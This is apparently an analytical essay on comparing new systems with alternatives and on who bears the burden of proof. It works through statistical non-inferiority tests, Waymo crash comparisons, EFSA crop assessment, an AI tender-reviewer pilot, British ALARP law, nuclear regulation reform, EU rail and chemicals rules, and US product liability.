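A margin of 1 percentage point allows 1,000 extra wrong figures over a year's 100,000 questions. The directors should accept that only in return for some other benefit, such as better resistance to hidden instructions. The developer has to set the margin before seeing any results, or it can pick one that the new system meets.

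### Choosing the comparator

An earlier version is usually the easiest comparator to test, because the developer owns it and it does the same job. A good result shows that an update did not make the system much less safe. The comparison does not detect faults that both versions share, and a long series of slightly worse updates can produce a system much less safe than the one first assessed.

Testing a design against an alternative can show whether a safer option exists. But the alternative may belong to a competitor, exist only as a drawing, or do a slightly different job.

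A comparison with current human practice shows whether the new system would reduce the harm people suffer today. Human practice usually has a long record, though often a badly kept one, and nobody ever had to prove that it was safe. A system can be safer than human practice and still cause harm its developer could easily have prevented.

The last possibility is to compare the system with having no system at all, which isolates the risk that the system adds. If only harm is counted, most systems do worse than this baseline, because a system that is never built can't injure anyone. The comparison becomes informative when the decision-maker also counts benefits, or when the system itself prevents some harm, as a fire alarm does.

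The choice of comparator can reverse the verdict. Design A, which would kill 8 people a year, looks excellent compared with the old system, which kills 40, but poor compared with design B, which would kill 1. A developer who is free to choose the comparator will choose the old system. For deciding whether to approve A today, the right comparator is whatever people would actually use if A were refused, represented by V in the approval formula.

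### How the null hypothesis assigns the burden

Suppose testers put 1,000 questions each to versions 3 and 4 of a system. Version 3 gets 20 wrong and version 4 gets 28. To decide whether version 4 is worse, a statistician starts from a null hypothesis, which is a statement to keep unless the data make it implausible. Anyone who disputes the null hypothesis must supply the evidence against it, so the choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof.

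In a test for a difference, the null hypothesis is that both versions fail equally often. The combined failure rate is 48 in 2,000, or 2.4%, which gives the difference a standard error of

√(0.024 × 0.976 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.0068,

or 0.68 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.8 points is only 1.17 standard errors from zero. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time (p ≈ 0.24). By the usual 5% standard the test finds no difference, and the developer can truthfully report that there was "no significant difference" in safety.

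In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that version 4 is worse by at least the margin. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is

0.8 + 1.645 × 0.68 ≈ 1.9 points.

This is above the margin of 1 point, so the null hypothesis stands and version 4 fails.

| | Test for a difference | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The versions fail equally often | Version 4 is worse by 1 point or more |
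| Who must overturn it | The sceptic | The developer |
| Result for 20 and 28 failures | No difference found | Non-inferiority not shown |
| Effect of running fewer trials | Usually helps the developer | Usually hurts the developer |

The last row shows why the choice matters in practice. With only 100 questions each, version 4 could fail 8 times and version 3 twice, and the difference would still not be significant by the same calculation (p ≈ 0.052). Even with 1,000 questions each, a test for a difference would miss a real rise from 2% to 3% about 70% of the time. A developer who relies on this test has a reason to keep the trial small, because smaller trials are more likely to miss a real increase in failures.

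A non-inferiority test gives the developer a reason to make the trial large. If both versions really fail 2% of the time, 1,000 questions each would give version 4 only about a 48% chance of passing. To raise that chance, called the power of the test, to 90%, the developer needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 3,400

questions for each version. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and the 1.282 gives a system that is just as good a 90% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple the number, to about 13,400. But if version 4 is really a little better, with a failure rate of 1.5%, about 1,300 questions each are enough. The burden is therefore heaviest for systems that are no better than what they replace.

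Testing both versions takes about 6,700 questions in total. By the same formula, showing that version 4 alone fails less than 3% of the time would take about 1,700, a quarter as many. But by testing both, the firm avoids relying on an old estimate of version 3's failure rate.

### Testing both systems on the same cases

The developer can often use fewer trials by putting the same questions to both versions. Some questions are hard for any assistant, perhaps because the document is a poor scan, and if version 4 happens to get more of them, it will look worse than it is. Paired testing removes that source of chance. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the measured difference, so the uncertainty comes only from questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

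If both versions fail on 2% of questions, the number of questions needed for 90% power depends on how many failures they share:

| Share of each version's failures that the other also makes | Questions needed, each put to both versions |
|---|---|
| None | 3,400 |
| Half | 1,700 |
| Four-fifths | 700 |

Pairing therefore helps when the two systems tend to fail on the same cases, which is likely for two versions of one program and less likely for a program and a person. It helps very little if their failures are unrelated.

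Pairing can also detect a difference that separate samples would miss. Suppose the 20 and 28 failures came from the same 1,000 questions, and both versions failed on 18 of those questions. Then version 3 alone failed on 2 questions, and version 4 alone failed on 10. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the test for a difference is now statistically significant, with version 4 worse. The upper bound on the difference falls from 1.9 to about 1.4 points, but version 4 still fails the non-inferiority test.

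The method requires cases that testers can use twice, such as a question or a recorded traffic scene. This excludes operations such as removing an appendix, which can be done only once per patient.

### Two tests for genetically modified crops

European food regulation is a practical example of reversing the null hypothesis. The European Food Safety Authority assesses a genetically modified crop by comparing it with a conventional counterpart, usually a nearly identical plant without the inserted gene. Researchers grow both in field trials and measure characteristics such as nutrient content.

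Companies used to analyse these trials in very different ways. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* (van der Voet, Perry and colleagues, 2011) mentions two published studies that tested only for differences. That method can treat the company unfairly, because a large and precise trial will detect differences too small to matter. In one of the two studies, the company's researchers had to explain away their significant results before they could conclude that the crop was safe. Another team did test for equivalence, but with limits of ±20% that van der Voet and colleagues call arbitrary.

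EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) proposed two tests, which EFSA later built into its guidance. The first compares the GM crop with its conventional counterpart, and its null hypothesis is that they don't differ. A significant difference is a possible hazard that needs further study. The second compares the GM crop with several commercial varieties that people have long eaten safely. Its null hypothesis is that the crop lies outside the normal range for those varieties, so the company must show with good enough data that it lies inside.

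Setting the normal limits for crops was difficult. For generic drugs, the agreed limit is that certain measures of how the body absorbs the drug must be within a factor of 1.25 of the original's. EFSA found that hardly anyone had set such limits for crops, so it asked companies to grow commercial varieties in the same trials. The range among those varieties provides the limits. Van der Voet and colleagues use the range that covers the middle 95% of varieties.

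That range is an estimate, and van der Voet and colleagues widen it to allow for the uncertainty, arguing that natural variation is narrower than the variation that would be safe. But this gives wider limits to a company with poor data on the commercial varieties, which restores some of the advantage of poor data that reversing the null hypothesis had removed. EFSA relies on minimum requirements for the trials to keep this effect small.

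In field trials, weather and soil add so much variation that a good crop can easily fail a strict equivalence test. Van der Voet and colleagues therefore sort results into four classes instead of two: equivalence, equivalence more likely than not, non-equivalence more likely than not, and non-equivalence. A crop is classed as equivalent only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within the equivalence limits. They say this strict test controls the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad variety, while a test that starts by assuming equivalence controls the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one.

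On this scale, version 4 of the file assistant would fall into the class "more likely than not", because its estimated difference of 0.8 points is within the margin but its upper bound of 1.9 is not. This result would meet a civil court's standard of proof, but not the 99% that the approval formula can require. Using four classes lets the decision-maker choose a standard and see how close the result was, which a bare "fail" would not show.

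Neither of EFSA's tests proves that a crop is safe. Van der Voet and colleagues say that their limits describe natural variation and are not true safety limits. A trial that measures 50 characteristics would produce about five significant differences by chance, because each test for a difference has a 10% false-alarm rate. Toxicologists still have to decide which differences matter. The equivalence test does stop a company from passing just because its trial was too small to find anything. Van der Voet (2019) pointed out to an EFSA workshop, in *Safety assessment of GMOs*, that limited data can never prove that a difference is zero, so the most a company can show is that it is small enough.

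### An AI reviewer for government tenders

Comparison is especially attractive when nobody knows the right answer. For example, officials who score bids for a government contract can rely only on their own judgement, and other officials may judge differently. Lee and colleagues propose a template for such cases, called the marginal-risk pattern. The developer claims that the AI system is at least as safe as a comparator on indirect measures, such as how consistent its answers are, how well it performs in controlled tasks, and how it behaves when people or other AI systems try to make it fail. The developer then shows that the difference in risk, Δ, is no larger than a margin, δ, at a stated level of confidence, and justifies the choice of comparator separately.

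Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to a pilot system in government. Previously, two officials scored each bid independently and settled disagreements by discussion or with a third person. The pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring criteria. The pilot's designers didn't train the model on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with the officials merely by imitating them.

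A pair of human reviewers and a human-AI pair each scored the same 200 synthetic tenders. The human pair's inconsistency averaged 3.0%, and the human-AI pair's averaged 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

The numbers are encouraging but give weaker support than that conclusion suggests. Lee and colleagues first define the difference in risk as 2.8% minus 3.0%, or −0.2 points. Later they give Δ as 2.8%, which is the mixed pair's inconsistency, and so test a single system against a fixed limit of 5%. If the 5% were a true non-inferiority margin, it would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%.

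They mention confidence intervals but don't report one for the difference. If each tender counts as one independent comparison, the upper bound is about 2.6 points. The mixed pair would then pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 1. Because both pairs scored the same tenders, a paired analysis might give a tighter bound.

Agreement is also a doubtful measure of safety, because the second reviewer is meant to catch the first one's mistakes. If the AI rates highly the same polished but unsound bids as its human partner, the two will agree more often and catch fewer errors. The team could test this by planting known errors in some tenders and counting how many each pair finds. Lee and colleagues also say they measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' reasons, but they give no figures for either. Their results therefore support a claim about consistency, but not the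 broader claim that the process is as safe and fair as before.

### Replacing a system with a good record

A developer replacing a proven system may want to skip most of the testing. If the old system worked well for years and the engineers believe the new one is better, the old system's record seems to count in the new one's favour. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) examines this problem.

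The old record can't lend more confidence than people have in the improvement. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system was reliable enough and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that both beliefs are true could be as low as

0.99 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.89.

The argument therefore guarantees only 89% confidence in the new system. More years of good service would raise the 99% confidence in the old system, but only evidence about the new system, such as the result of a non-inferiority test, can raise the 90% confidence that it is at least as safe as the old one.

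Certainty that the new system is better doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the requirement is no more than one failure in 5,000 uses. From the old system's record, the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that it failed once in 10,000 uses, which is acceptable, and a 10% chance that it failed once in 1,000. The replacement then passes 3,000 trials without a failure. If the assessor starts from the same 90% and 10% for the replacement, the clean trials cut the chance that it is unacceptable to

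(0.10 × 0.050) / (0.10 × 0.050 + 0.90 × 0.741) ≈ 0.7%,

where 0.050 and 0.741 are the chances of a clean record at the two failure rates.

An assessor who simply transfers the old system's record to its replacement can be too confident, even when the replacement is certainly better. Suppose that, if the old system was the bad kind, the improvement only halved its failure rate, to once in 2,000 uses. The replacement would still be unacceptable, but its chance of passing all 3,000 trials would be 22% instead of 5%. The probability that it is unacceptable after the clean trials is then about 3.2%, more than four times the first estimate. The probability is higher because the partial repair, while making the system safer, also made its remaining faults harder to find.

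### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has produced the largest body of evidence comparing an automated system with current human practice. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, was published in 2025 by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. According to Human Progress, a website that summarised the results, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human rate at intersections, 92% lower for crashes with pedestrians and 82% lower for crashes with cyclists.

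Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

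The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. Waymo argues that chance variation in the human crash rate hardly matters, because people drive billions of miles in the same cities. The reductions are so large that the choice of margin doesn't matter either. The table doesn't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's total distance has only just approached the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show this.

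A larger uncertainty is whether the human crash rate is right. The earlier *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) called for research to reduce "systematic uncertainty in the benchmark rates", which more driving won't remove.

The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, so a national correction may be wrong for any one of them.

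The place and the unit of measurement matter even more. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it gives for human drivers. It would look only 13% better against Kalra and Paddock's national figure, which works out at 0.77 injuries per million miles. Waymo has good reasons not to use that figure. It includes motorways and quiet country roads, omits unreported injuries, and counts injured people, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes where somebody was hurt. Still, a reader who sees only "82% fewer" can't tell how much the result depends on these choices.

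An independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has confirmed the general result (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). As of July 2026, the paper had been submitted to a journal but not yet published there. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 crashes serious enough to involve the police in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in the number of crashes, the reduction is roughly 60% to 75%.

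To match human police reports, the IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample, which came from several companies. The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. That figure covers a different outcome and period, so it doesn't contradict the 35%, but a regulator there would want to know the reason for the gap.

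Critics also ask whether average human drivers are the right comparator, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for such driving. Drivers of newer cars are easier to separate out. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The second comparison is stricter, but it doesn't isolate careful drivers.

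Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using human drivers as the standard and prefers public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. It also notes that crash counts omit other harms, such as blocked emergency vehicles and the traffic that empty taxis add. These objections matter for other decisions, such as whether a city should spend money on buses or make room for more taxis, but they don't weaken the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers.

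Waymo says that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't establish that its system is "safe enough". It argues that the system is safe enough in a separate safety case before releasing each configuration. The safety case has to come first, because Waymo could collect the miles needed for the comparison only by putting driverless cars on public roads. Whoever allowed the first cars had to rely on other evidence, and the comparison could only show afterwards whether that decision had been right.

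## Who must show that a safer alternative exists, or does not?

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because people already drove in the same cities and the police had counted their crashes. For many systems, there are no such figures, and nobody knows whether a safer alternative is available. A court or regulator still has to decide, so the law has to settle who loses when that question is unanswered. British safety law, EU rules on railways and chemicals, and American product liability law settle this differently.

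### A collapse in a coal mine

Part of the side of an underground road in a British colliery gave way because of a hidden defect and killed a timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to do so. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice organisation, the employer lost because its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road artificially, although more than half of the existing roads already had such support.

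In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a calculation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

Placing the burden on the owner removes much of the incentive not to look for alternatives. The Coal Board might have been able to show that supports would cost far too much, but it had no calculation to offer, and under the law, that counted against the Board. The alternative was easy to find, though, because other roads in the mine already had supports. The judgment gives less guidance on how far an owner must search for a precaution that nobody has tried.

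### What "reasonably practicable" costs

Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Parliament used similar words, "so far as is reasonably practicable", in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covers most British workplaces. ASEMS states that military safety cases must also document that all identified risks are tolerable and ALARP. A design whose risk is well below the acceptance threshold can therefore still fail because its developer left out a cheap improvement.

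The test fits in one line. Let C be the cost of a safety measure, H the value of the harm it would prevent, and k the factor by which cost must exceed benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. The developer may leave the measure out only if

C > k × H.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set k at 1. *Edwards* requires a higher value but gives no figure. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton for the UK government, reports that the nuclear industry sets k at 10 for risks at the top of the tolerable range, falling to 1 at the bottom. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, a developer whose risk is at the top of the range must spend up to £20 million to prevent one.

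In the two-design example, B costs £1 million per death prevented, so the developer of A would have to build B even if k were 1. If B instead cost £100 million per death prevented, it would exceed even the £20 million limit, and A would pass.

A high k also makes it harder for the developer to reject a safety measure on the grounds that it might not work. Suppose a measure costs £1 million and would prevent one death if it works, and let q be the probability that it works. Its expected benefit is q × £2 million. With k at 1, the developer can reject the measure if q is below 50%; with k at 10, only if q is below 5%. This is why people who think a safety measure is speculative dislike the word "gross", though no court has put the test in these terms.

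The answer also depends on how long the system will stay in use. ASEMS advises project teams with older equipment to consider how much exposure to risk remains in its service life before deciding how deeply to study it. A £20 million modification that prevents one death every two years costs £1.3 million per death prevented on equipment with 30 years left, and £10 million on equipment with four. The arithmetic is sound, but an operator can benefit from putting off the question, because the modification becomes harder to justify as the remaining service life shortens.

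### Proving it in a criminal court

*Edwards* was a civil case, but section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* places the same burden of proof on employers in criminal trials. If an employer faces prosecution for failing to do something so far as is reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The prosecution must still show that the employer exposed somebody to a risk. The employer must then prove on the balance of probabilities that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

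The MP Trevor Skeet soon asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution, as Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) records. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, because defendants would "already have considered as part of their statutory duty" what means of protection were practicable. By this reasoning, employers need only produce under section 40 the result of work they should have done anyway. According to *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, a note by the law firm CMS, Crown Courts later gave conflicting decisions on the section, and the Court of Appeal appears to have resolved the conflict in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in December 2002. It held that the reverse burden is compatible with the presumption of innocence.

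Walker's reason works well for a large company that has engineers and keeps records. A small employer may have made a sensible choice without writing anything down, and could struggle to prove it years later. Hindsight makes the proof harder, because after an accident everyone knows which precaution would have prevented it. The employer has to show why that precaution looked unreasonable beforehand, when it was one of perhaps fifty.

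If the prosecution instead had to prove that the employer could reasonably have done more, inspectors would need to know the employer's costs, layout and working methods well enough to design the precaution themselves. The employer already has that information. That is a better reason for section 40 than the one Walker gave.

### Options in the assessment of one reactor

Nuclear regulators apply the same principle before anything has gone wrong. In a Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design before anyone builds it at a British site. The company submits one design, often one already running abroad, and ONR doesn't rank it against a rival company's reactor. The alternatives considered are possible changes to the submitted design. In its guidance, ONR expects the company to look for such changes and to justify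 rejecting any that would reduce the risk.

Two sets of numbers limit the search. A Basic Safety Level marks the top of the tolerable range, and a new plant should at least meet it. A Basic Safety Objective marks the point below which ONR no longer considers it worthwhile to examine the safety case further. For a member of the public, the first is the legal dose limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) of radiation a year. Fingleton shows where the second comes from. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general safety regulator, treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, and the standard model of radiation risk puts the chance of a fatal cancer at 5% per sievert. Dividing one by the other gives

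0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year.

A company that reaches the objective of 0.02 mSv must still reduce the dose further if that is reasonably practicable, although the inspector may stop there. For comparison, the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. Below the objective, the company formally bears the risk that an option nobody has examined was reasonably practicable, but ONR is unlikely to raise it.

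Inspectors also use as a baseline "relevant good practice", meaning established ways of controlling a hazard. If other plants have a safety feature, the company has to adopt it or explain why not. This keeps the search manageable because it concentrates on options somebody has already tried, like the supports in the colliery. Each new plant can also raise the standard for the next, whether or not the risk justifies a higher one.

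Fingleton describes a case from the assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for reactors of this type. Hitachi-GE argued that this was ALARP and cited experience abroad. Some inspectors disagreed and pointed to Sizewell B, a British reactor of a fundamentally different design, where lifts are limited to 30 cm. They suggested dual lifting systems, ramps or a major redesign of the building. One ramp would have needed a structure 230 metres long, and some of the proposals would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after Hitachi-GE had spent a lot of time and money answering the challenge.

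An inspector only has to suggest an option, and the company must then show that it is grossly disproportionate. Companies often decide that it is easier to add the feature than to argue. Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to two ventilation systems, and Fingleton puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, that is 0.0001 mSv a year, which by the standard model lowers a person's yearly risk of death by five in a billion. Even if a million people received the full benefit, the filters would prevent one death every 200 years. At £2 million per death, that is worth £10,000 a year, or £100,000 with k at 10. Fingleton calls the change expensive but gives no figure.

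Both stories come from a taskforce whose job was to find waste, and it did not publish the evidence behind its case studies. ONR might describe the fuel pool differently. But the taskforce blames companies as well as inspectors. It found that most companies' ALARP arguments are qualitative and that few companies cost their options. A company that has not done Asquith's calculation will find it hard to prove that a ramp would be out of all proportion. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did push back over earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

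### The attempt to change the test

In November 2025 the taskforce recommended that ministers drop "gross" from the test. A developer would have to do what is proportionate, considering the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could affect, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. In the formula, k would move towards 1.

Another of its recommendations would shift the burden of proof. The government would define which nuclear risks are broadly acceptable, and regulators would treat risks at or below that level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". At present, the company has to show that nothing more is reasonably practicable, whatever the level of risk. Under the proposal, anyone who wanted a further improvement to a low-risk plant would have to make the case for it, and the company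 would not have to make the improvement if nobody could show whether it was reasonably practicable.

This would avoid much argument about filters. It could also lose some good improvements, because a very small risk can still be worth reducing if doing so costs almost nothing. If a reactor exposes 100,000 people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, it will kill about six of them over 60 years. A £50,000 change that halved the risk would be well worth the money, but nobody would have a duty to look for it.

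The taskforce also says that the courts have contradicted each other. In early judgments, they considered whether precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and in later ones they required gross disproportion. Lord Mance then called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording" in the Supreme Court. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) dates the court's examination of the test to 2011. Lawyers still disagree about whether Lord Mance's remark is binding. This uncertainty is a fair argument for clarifying the law. The taskforce's claim that other countries don't use the concept is weaker. It may hold for nuclear regulation, but the general workplace safety laws of Australia and New Zealand both require considering whether the cost of a precaution is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk.

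The UK government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, but its plans are more cautious than that suggests. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than replace it, as the taskforce had wanted. It planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of 2026, while keeping the existing level of protection. It also asked an expert panel to clarify which nuclear risks are broadly acceptable, and ruled out changes to the legal dose limits or the radiation model.

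Progress since then has been slow. The King's Speech in May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but a minister's answer from June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Power* (2026), says only that the government will introduce the Bill when parliamentary time allows. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a late-July article by barristers, found very little in the speech about the Bill's contents. According to UA.News' *United Kingdom plans to update nuclear rules by 2027*, the Centre for British Progress found in September that the government had implemented only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

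The 1974 Act governs other high-hazard industries as well as nuclear power, so a new definition of proportionality could apply to all of them, as 39 Essex Chambers point out. Most of the taskforce's evidence concerns nuclear projects, and it offers little reason to think that operators of oil platforms or chemical works spend too much on safety.

### As safe as a railway that already works

EU rail law makes comparison optional. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company (the "proposer") that wants to make a significant change to the railway must show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable. The proposer chooses whether to do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body checks the work but may not dictate the method.

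Suppose a company wants to install electronic signalling of a type that already controls another line. The older installation can serve as the reference system only if it has proven acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operating and environmental conditions. If it meets all these requirements, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable for the new installation too.

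If trains on the new line run at 200 km/h and those on the old line at 120 km/h, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe despite the higher speed. If it can't, it must add safety measures and justify them by one of the other two methods. Any remaining doubt about whether the new system is as safe as the old one therefore counts against the proposer.

The requirement that the older system would still qualify for approval prevents a company from choosing an obsolete signal box as its comparator and claiming credit for doing better. American regulators rely on a related idea when they clear many medical devices by their similarity to earlier ones.

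But nobody has to check whether a third system would be safer than both the proposed system and the reference. A company that matches the reference has nothing more to show, even if a much better design is on sale at the same price, and a company that expects an unfavourable comparison can choose another method. Using a reference makes approval cheaper and more predictable, and it bases the comparison on a working railway with a safety record rather than on a forecast. This may be a sensible trade-off for a mature technology with few accidents. It is a worse one where designs are improving quickly, because the reference will usually lag behind.

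### Chemicals that need a reason to stay

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, comes much closer to what the Wingspread participants wanted. After a set date, companies need permission to use a dangerous substance that the EU has placed on its authorisation list. If an applicant can't show adequate control of the risk, as often happens with carcinogens that have no known safe dose, Article 60(4) lets the European Commission grant permission only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and "there are no suitable alternative substances or technologies".

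The applicant must submit an analysis of alternatives, and outsiders can send in information about substitutes. Expert committees review both before the Commission decides. A substitute has to lower the overall risk, and the Commission must consider whether it is technically and economically feasible for the applicant.

In 2016 the Commission authorised several uses of two lead chromate pigments in products such as industrial paints and plastics. Sweden challenged the decision in court, arguing that substitutes were already on the market. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16), the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019. It held that the applicant has to prove that no suitable alternative is available, so opponents don't have to prove that a substitute works. It also held that the Commission must refuse authorisation if more than negligible uncertainty remains about this.

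The terms of the authorisation weakened the Commission's position. They limited the pigments to uses where substitutes really did perform inadequately, and required users to report on this. To the court, this suggested that the Commission had not finished its own assessment and had left users to decide whether an alternative existed. Any regulator that deals with doubt by attaching conditions risks the same problem, because a condition can sensibly limit a risk but can't replace a finding that the law requires before approval.

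The Commission appealed. In February 2021 the Court of Justice (C-389/19 P) upheld the annulment but kept the authorisation in effect until the Commission had decided the application again. Companies could therefore still use the pigments more than four years after the original decision. An applicant is supposed to lose when there is doubt, but may be able to keep selling while officials and judges consider it.

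Applicants can reasonably object to this standard because it is hard to prove that no suitable alternative exists, even for one factory. A pigment maker may have hundreds of customers who need different colours, finishes and weather resistance, and may not know enough about their work to show that none of them has an alternative. But if a weaker standard let applicants win by showing only that the availability of alternatives was unclear, they would again have little reason to look for them.

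### Americans who must find the better design

In American product liability law, the injured person usually bears the burden of proof. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarised the law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under section 2(b), a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person must prove that this alternative was, or reasonably could have been, available when the product went on sale. A restatement is not itself law, and each state's courts decide whether to follow it.

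The claimant doesn't have to build the alternative. An expert can testify that a manufacturer could have adopted it, and the court then weighs its effects on cost, usefulness, durability and appearance. The claimant may not need an expert if the improvement is obvious.

Massachusetts has a similar requirement. Carlos Osorio injured his hand on a table saw there, and his lawyers compared it with a saw that can detect contact with flesh and stop the blade almost at once. The inventor of that technology testified. The manufacturer objected that the technology would make a cheap, light saw heavier and more expensive, but the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. If nobody had invented the technology, Osorio would have found it much harder to win his case, even with an equally severe injury from the same saw.

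The main objection to making the claimant prove that a safer alternative exists is that the manufacturer knows far more about the design. A claimant can demand documents once a lawsuit begins, but needs an expert to interpret them, and the expert may cost more than the compensation for a modest injury. The documents also can't reveal an alternative that the manufacturer never considered. In 1997, Connecticut's supreme court rejected an absolute requirement to prove an alternative, partly because of the burden it placed on injured people.

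California had already gone further in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its operator on sloping ground. The state's supreme court held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, taking into account the feasibility and cost of a safer design. The court thought that the manufacturer had most of the evidence, and this reasoning is close to that behind section 40.

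Manufacturers reply that almost any product could be safer in some respect, and that jurors who see an injured person will give too little weight to the thousands of customers who wanted something lighter or cheaper. The Restatement's rule at least requires someone to describe a better product before a court finds the existing one defective. But the rule applies only after an injury, so it can prevent the first injury only by making manufacturers fear a verdict.

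### When the evidence is missing

Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the British employer, while the Restatement puts it on the American claimant. Both use the balance of probabilities, so they lead to different outcomes only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a decision-maker hears all the evidence and sees a 30% chance that a suitable safer alternative was available. The employer would be acquitted, having shown that probably nothing more was reasonably practicable, and the claimant would fail, because an alternative was not more likely than not. The EU would refuse to authorise a chemical on the same evidence, because 30% is not negligible.

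The difference is much larger when nobody has studied the alternatives. A British employer with no evidence about them loses, as the Coal Board did, while an American manufacturer in the same position wins unless the injured person pays an expert to provide that evidence.

| Regime | Who produces the alternative | Who must persuade | What happens if its availability stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
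| UK prosecution under section 40 | The employer should have looked for options; the prosecution may point to others | The employer | The court convicts |
| UK reactor design assessment | The company lists options; inspectors may suggest more | The company | The regulator can withhold approval, and the company often adds the feature |
| EU rail rule | The proposer, if it chooses to compare | The proposer, who must show equal safety | Nothing, because nobody has to look for a safer system |
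| REACH, Article 60(4) | The applicant, with information from outsiders | The applicant | The Commission must refuse |
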